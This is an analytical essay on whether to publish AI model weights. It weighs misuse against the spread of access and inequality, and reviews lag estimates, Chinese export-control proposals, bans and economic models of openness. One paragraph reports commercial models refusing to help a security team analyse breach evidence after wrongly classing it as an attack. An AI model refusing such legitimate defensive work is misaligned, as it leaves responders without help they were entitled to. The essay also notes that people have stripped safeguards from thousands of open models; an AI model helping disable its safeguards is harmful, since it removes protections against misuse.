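In this model, the amount of opportunistic misuse matters much more than how quickly adversaries find substitutes, which matters no more than the risk that a provider fails badly. This implies that debates about open weights, which often concentrate on whether China or organised criminals could get the capability anyway, should give at least as much attention to people who would cause harm only if a capable model were easy to download.

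The case for release also depends on defenders making good use of the weights. The share of cases in which safeguarded open weights are the best option rises from 26.8 to 60.4 percent as defenders gain more from working in large numbers. In a separate test, Commey assumes that defenders and sophisticated adversaries both need time to put published weights to use. Immediate release then beats the defender-first window only if defenders are quicker.

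### How far behind open models are

Nobody has measured the substitution rates of adversaries or defenders. The nearest available figure is how long open models take to roughly match the best closed models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same test score. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month earlier, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

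Other estimates of the general lag are similar. In May, Epoch AI put the average since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on a comparison of the length of tasks that models can complete.

The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier, but AISI considers this weaker evidence because it ran fewer simulations. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

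These figures come from different tests, so they do not establish that the gap shrank and then widened again. But AISI did warn that its result might not last, because two closed models had made unusually large advances in April that no open model it tested had matched. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in cybersecurity at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

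AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. If an adversary can get a capability only by waiting for open weights, an average wait of three months corresponds to a substitution rate of 4 a year, the rate in Commey's 11 percent example, and a six-month wait corresponds to 2 a year. With a one-year window, defenders who need five months to deploy protection would succeed 38 percent of the time if the average wait were three months and 55 percent if it were six. The difference between the general lag and the cybersecurity lag therefore has a large effect on defenders' chances of success.

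Even so, the lag is only a rough guide to how long anyone has to wait. An adversary who can steal or develop an equivalent may have it sooner. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would give defenders inside those companies more time. And many people who can download a model can't run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for Kimi K3, which rules out running it on the computers of a typical small organisation, such as a hospital or a criminal gang.

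The lag also creates a problem in applying Commey's simulation to one company. The simulation assumes that opportunistic misusers find no substitute under controlled access, but they can download a competitor's open model as easily as anyone else. If equivalent weights will appear after four months whatever one developer does, withholding only delays opportunistic misuse by four months. Both the safety gained by withholding and the benefits lost are then much smaller than in the simulation. The simulation, which treats the gap between control and release as permanent, better describes a decision by governments that could stop every developer from publishing.

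### Limits on publishing weights

No government has gone that far. According to Mozilla, "Washington debated a ban and declined it" in the summer of 2026. China, which publishes the best open models, has moved towards export controls but still officially encourages openness.

Announcement No. 48 of China's commerce and science ministries (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026) proposes adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment from 16 October to 15 November. Until the revised list takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the recipient, destination and intended use. Exports already under way must also be registered.

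The draft would not ban open weights. It excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A ministry spokesperson said in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that companies that want to open-source AI technology would get an automatic licence, essentially as soon as they declare it. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code, but only restrict exports of AI that helps find security flaws, which makes sense because defenders need that AI too.

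Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that, under China's revision of its technology export rules, installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app or online service would not. The rules would thus be stricter about copies that leave the developer's control, as they should be if the irreversibility argument is right.

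Even if licences are automatic at first, the government could later restrict them. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing could shut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now. Two months earlier, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued that China had not decided how to balance openness and control. President Xi Jinping called for both in a speech in July.

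If China did stop the supply, Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain available because its weights are already public. The lag would then grow until a developer elsewhere published a better open model. That might take months rather than years if American developers kept up their present pace, since by Raschka's measure their best open model is about three months behind Kimi. For countries that rely on Chinese models, the larger concern might be whether they could keep running AI on their own terms. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* discusses the implications for this kind of AI sovereignty.

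A ban on publication is easiest to enforce against developers, because few companies can train a model near the frontier, governments know who they are, and the weights are still on their computers. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. For instance, a government could order large download sites and cloud companies to remove a model. That would make the model harder to find for casual users, to whom easy access matters most, but it wouldn't affect people who already had copies.

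How much a ban achieves also depends on how many developers it covers. Suppose that five developers would each publish an equivalent model at a rate of 0.6 a year. The average wait until one of them publishes is then four months. If one country bans publication by three of them, the wait rises to ten months, and if a wider agreement leaves only one developer free to publish, it rises to 20 months. A national ban therefore adds some delay, but each further developer covered adds more than the one before. Leakage between countries limits a ban in the same way that it limits a slowdown in development.

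American courts might limit how the US government can regulate model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open weights at all.

A ban on using open models would be worse targeted than a ban on publishing them, because defenders such as hospitals and software companies would obey it while adversaries such as hostile states and criminals would not. Suppose both groups could otherwise obtain substitutes at a rate of 3 a year, and the ban cut the defenders' rate to 0.7. After one year, 95 percent of adversaries would have the capability, compared with only half of defenders.

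The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 illustrates what defenders could lose without public weights. Commey recounts that the company's security team tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused, apparently because their safeguards misclassified the evidence as an attack, so the team completed the work with GLM-5.2 on its own computers. This is a single case, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen. It also doesn't prove that the weights had to be public. Commey suggests that providers could instead give vetted responders a private copy, or an emergency mode that accepts such material and logs its use.

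## Weighing misuse against inequality in deciding on openness

Publishing a model's weights spreads profit, control and access more widely, including to people and countries that could not otherwise afford a capable model, but it also helps attackers. Keeping the model closed limits misuse but leaves one company with the profits and the choice of who may use it. A government that cares about inequality therefore has to decide how much misuse to accept in return for a more equal distribution of profit, control and access.

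### How open weights could reduce inequality

Openness tends to lower prices, because anyone with enough computers can sell access to an open model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies in which open models cost 70 to 90 percent less than closed models of similar ability. In September 2026 Mozilla found a smaller price difference between the best models, with the best open model costing 60 percent as much as the best closed one and scoring three points lower on a general index. Developers of open models can also raise prices. In August DeepSeek raised its output price to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the previous level, but other companies can host the same weights and undercut it.

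People can also adapt open weights to needs too small to interest a large company. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal.

Competition from open models moves income from AI companies to their customers. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the gap in ability between the best closed and open models roughly halved over the period it covers. It estimates the gain to software developers who choose between these models at 18 percent of yearly revenue from paid models, or 49 percent under an alternative estimate. This large transfer goes from AI investors to software developers, so it does not show that poor people gained.

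Open models also give customers bargaining power, because a company that could run one on its own computers can refuse a price rise even if it never switches. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88 percent of American companies' use of AI through programming interfaces. Its author works for Reflection, which builds open models, but if the figure is right, concentration on that scale weakens customers' bargaining position.

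The last channel is political. A Chatham House essay argues that only wider access to AI can reduce the risk of a few companies controlling it. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* presents open models as a tool for activists against authoritarian rule. Activists can run these models without a company reading their messages or closing their accounts. A secret police force can do the same, whereas the provider of a closed model could cut it off. Openness therefore protects people more reliably against a powerful company than against a powerful state.

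Lower prices have not always been enough to make open models widely used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites a finding that closed models had 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue, although open models cost a sixth as much to deploy. Mozilla reports that by August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. But OpenRouter's customers can compare prices for every request, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most companies.

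### Where computing power is scarce

Open weights are of limited use to people who can't run them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses a classification of countries into a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips for running models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. It argues that organisations in most countries must choose between running a limited model on ordinary servers and sending their data to a foreign provider. Open weights still help these organisations a little because foreign hosts compete on price, but the organisations remain dependent on those hosts.

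Smaller models reduce the problem but perform worse. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scores 23 points below. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) finds a similar divide in research, where use of the largest open models is more concentrated than use of any other kind.

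Jamison and Yu find that openness attracts fewer extra users as models improve. In their estimates, the effect of openness on adoption is proportional to

$$6.45-14.92\,q$$

where q is a model's quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect is strong at the median quality of 0.17, disappears at 0.43 and is negative for the best models in their data. They suggest that better models need more computing power than many developers have, though their data cannot confirm this explanation.

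Surveys provide little evidence about the poorest countries. Mozilla reports one in which 79 percent of developers use open models and 71 percent use closed ones. Open models are more widely used in every region listed except South America and Western Europe. The most common complaint is the cost of computing, at 27 percent, and that share differs little between most regions. But the regional breakdown has no entry for Africa, and a survey of working developers misses anyone who couldn't afford to start.

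### An example with two groups

No published formal model appears to weigh misuse and inequality together. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* comes closest. It counts gains such as privacy, competition and local control, and losses when a provider shuts users out, but it values a dollar the same whether a rich or a poor person receives it.

An invented example can show what such a model would need. Society consists of two equally large groups, and everyone has log utility, so an extra dollar is worth more to the poorer group. The last column gives the income that would produce the same total welfare if everybody had it, which here is the square root of the product of the two groups' incomes.

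| Policy | Richer group's income | Poorer group's income | Average | Equivalent equal income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 150 | 50 | 100 | 86.6 |
| Open, without misuse | 115 | 75 | 95 | 92.9 |
| Closed, with payments to the poorer group | 110 | 80 | 95 | 93.8 |

Openness lowers average income here, perhaps because AI companies invest less, but it is still better than a closed model without payments unless misuse destroys more than about 6.7 percent of everyone's consumption.

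This limit depends on how much society dislikes inequality. If a dollar had the same value for everyone, the closed model would be better even without misuse. With γ at 2 instead of 1, openness would be worthwhile as long as misuse destroyed less than 17 percent of consumption.

It also matters who bears the losses from misuse. If both groups lose the same percentage of their income, openness remains the better choice as long as misuse takes less than about 13 out of a combined income of 190. That limit rises to 15 if only the richer group loses, and falls below 10 if only the poorer group does. Fraud against people with few savings therefore weakens the case for openness more than an equally costly attack on a bank's shareholders.

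Rare disasters weigh more heavily against openness than their average losses suggest. A 10 percent chance of losing half of all consumption would be enough to cancel the advantage of openness, and so would a 1.5 percent chance of losing 99 percent. The average losses are 5 percent and 1.5 percent, both smaller than the guaranteed loss needed to cancel that advantage.

Even without misuse, scarce computing power can reverse the result. If the poorer group lacked the computing power to make much use of the weights and earned only 60 instead of 75, openness would be worth 83.1, less than the closed model. A government that wants openness to reduce inequality may therefore have to pay for computers too.

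### Payments instead of openness

In the table's last row, the richer group gives up 40 and the poorer group receives 30, because a quarter of the money is lost in the transfer. The result is slightly better than openness without misuse and much better than openness with it. Economists usually recommend one policy instrument for each aim, a rule they associate with the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen. Here, controlled access would limit misuse and payments would limit inequality, instead of one policy serving both aims poorly.

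Even if the government chose the size of the payments well, at least 71 cents of each dollar would have to reach the poorer group for the closed model with payments to beat openness without misuse.

The payments also have to be made, and the people who would pay gain power from a closed model and can use it to resist. A government that must choose before it knows whether the payments will come should keep the model closed only if it thinks they are at least 87 percent likely, assuming openness brings no misuse. This threshold falls as the harm from misuse rises, and is 36 percent if misuse would destroy 4 percent of consumption.

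That gamble is worse across borders. American voters might tax an American AI company to help American workers, but they are much less likely to send the money to Kenya. A planner who counts everyone in the world equally should therefore give more weight to openness than one who counts only Americans.

The irreversibility of open release is also an advantage when the concern is inequality, though not when it is security. Because nobody can take back published weights, people would keep access to the model even if a later government cancelled their payments. That access loses value as the model ages, since a right to use an old model is worth little if all the good jobs require a new one.

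Openness can also make payments harder to fund. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, points out that opening a concentrated market may be fairer but shrinks the profits a government could tax. He suggests public ownership as an alternative to taxes, and cites Singapore and Abu Dhabi, where governments collect investment returns directly. A government that wants both openness and generous payments would need to tax the wider gains from AI as well as developers' profits.

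Cheaper closed access is a compromise. In Lehr and Restrepo's analysis, for instance, a public-spirited developer usually charges less than a profit-maximising one. Low prices would spread the economic benefits, and closed access would keep monitoring in place, but the provider would still decide who could use the model and on what terms.

### What openness does to competition and investment

Companies will respond to any rule about openness, and researchers have built several economic models to predict how. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) ask how a regulator should define an open model when the law gives such models exemptions, as the EU's AI Act does. They describe one company that develops a general AI model and chooses how open to make it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and another that adapts it to a particular use. The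 regulator sets the minimum level that counts as open and a penalty for models below it.

Openness makes adaptation cheaper, but the developer gives up revenue and must pay to prepare the release. The next table applies the paper's formulas to a weak model (initial quality 0.1) and a strong one (initial quality 1), assuming that the two companies would share the revenue from a closed model equally.

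| | Weak model, closed | Weak model, half open | Strong model, closed | Strong model, half open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's payoff | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.490 | −0.150 |
| Adapting company's payoff | 0.050 | 0.144 | 0.500 | 0.814 |
| Total | 0.099 | 0.178 | 0.990 | 0.664 |

A penalty of 0.015 would be enough to make the developer of the weak model open it halfway. The total payoff would rise by 80 percent, so both companies could gain if they renegotiated their shares. The developer of the strong model would rather pay the penalty than open it halfway, and would withdraw the model if the penalty exceeded 0.49. Qiu and colleagues conclude that openness rules can benefit both sides when models are weak, but at best move income from one side to the other when models are strong.

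Weak AI models are usually less useful to attackers as well, which would strengthen this conclusion, but the economic model used by Qiu and colleagues doesn't include misuse. They acknowledge that a regulator must also consider safety risks. Their totals also leave out the public, so those totals can't show whether consumers would be better off.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, which they revised heavily in November 2026, add a rival. An established developer sets its price and openness, a customer builds an application on its model, and a competitor then offers another model. The customer's experience with the first model is a reason to stay, but whatever the developer has published also makes the competitor's model easier to adapt. When the two charge the same price, the customer stays if

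$$kQ_1\ge\eta_1$$

Here Q₁ is how much work the customer has put into adapting the first model, k is how much that experience lowers later costs, and η₁ is how open the developer was.

If k is low, the developer opens its model fully, charges a high price and lets the customer leave. If k is intermediate, it still charges a high price but restricts openness to keep the customer. If k is high, it cuts the price so that the customer gains more experience, which allows the developer to be more open without losing the customer.

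A law requiring full openness would remove the developer's reason to keep its price low, because the customer would leave anyway. The developer would then raise its price, and the customer might do less adaptation. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap if the early loss is larger than the later gain from easier switching.

The trap is small in their main numerical example. Recalculating the example from their formulas shows that the law would lower welfare only in the top 4 percent of the range they allow for k, and by less than 9 percent. The law would more than double welfare where the developer would otherwise restrict openness. The trap can disappear if customers can use their experience with a new model.

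This is not yet a strong case for compulsory openness, because Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying AI models fixed. Their analysis therefore cannot account for the usual objection to such a law, which is that companies would spend less on improving models they had to give away. It also leaves out any safety benefits and, like the analysis by Qiu and colleagues, the harm from misuse.

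Jamison and Yu's estimates suggest that openness can also encourage investment. They studied 95 open models from five companies between July 2023 and October 2025. Having a hundred more developers build on a model was associated with an increase of 0.05 in the quality of the next version, on the same 0-to-1 scale. Companies can learn from what others do with their models, which helps to explain why they accept the immediate costs of openness. But Jamison and Yu had no data on closed models, so their estimates can't show how much closed developers would invest if they had to open their models. The estimates also leave out harm to outsiders.

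By contrast, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that as open models caught up, the competitive pressure that erodes a closed model's value about doubled, and the gap between its value to society and its developer's earnings from it widened. The wider gap would be a reason to subsidise research if more powerful models were harmless.

If advanced AI systems are dangerous, less investment in them can be a benefit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that race for a prize and share the risk of a disaster. If they all publish their capability findings at once, none can get ahead, so none has a reason to rush. In an example with three laboratories, this lowers the share devoted to capability research to 0.06 percent, which is what they would choose if they decided together. Removing only the contest would lower it to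 0.33 percent. The result requires every laboratory to publish all its capability findings, and it covers only the laboratories' own research, not what outsiders might do with published weights.

Bond yields also seem to move differently around open and closed AI releases. Björkegren studied 23 open and 24 closed releases from late 2022 to 2025. Over the 15 trading days before and after a typical closed release, the yield on long-term US government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points. It rose by about as much around a typical open release. Investors might expect open models to spread the gains more widely, or to lead more companies to borrow to install them. Other news on the same dates could also explain the difference, as Björkegren warns, so the result is weak evidence about who gains from openness.

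### The economists' statement and the case against it

The thirty signatories of Mozilla's statement include Claudia Goldin, a Nobel laureate, and David Autor, who is known for his research on technology and jobs. They expect open-source AI to help start-ups enter the market and non-profit organisations that can't justify paying for a closed model when they don't yet know whether it will work. They compare open-source AI to encryption, which politicians once feared would help criminals but which made online commerce possible.

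The comparison is only partly convincing, because encryption hides a criminal's messages, whereas a capable AI model can help commit the crime. The signatories believe openness generally helps people make AI applications safe, but they accept that there is "vigorous debate" about whether it helps malicious users. They nevertheless conclude that open-source AI will bring large benefits at "very low cost", without estimating that cost.

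Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, go further and support openness even for AI much more capable than today's. They argue that openness would help more people work on alignment and would preserve a balance of power. They accept that nobody can recall an open model and that the debate about such advanced AI is highly speculative, and both points are reasons for caution.

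The case against openness is that open models are harder to control at every stage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that people have already modified thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Anthropic warned in September that the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that warning because it sells closed models. Nvidia, whose chief executive wants more American open models, also has a commercial interest, since it can sell chips to everyone who runs them.

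*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that society can tolerate more dangerous capabilities in a closed model than in an open one, provided the company behind it governs itself well. Closed models can still be misused, however. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that many harms depend more on how capable and widely available a model is than on how open it is.

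The result of the two-group example depends on the cost of misuse as a share of consumption, which neither side has estimated. That cost surely differs between models. A system that diagnoses cassava disease could hardly do more harm than good, but a model that made it much easier to produce a pandemic virus could, even if misuse were very unlikely. Applying the same rule to all open weights would therefore be wrong for one of these models.

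In their statement, the economists expect different regulators to take different views, with competition agencies perhaps favouring openness and security agencies working to reduce misuse. That division of labour works for prices, computing grants and security fixes. But somebody with authority over both agencies would still have to decide whether to allow a particular model's release, because its weights can't be both public and secret.
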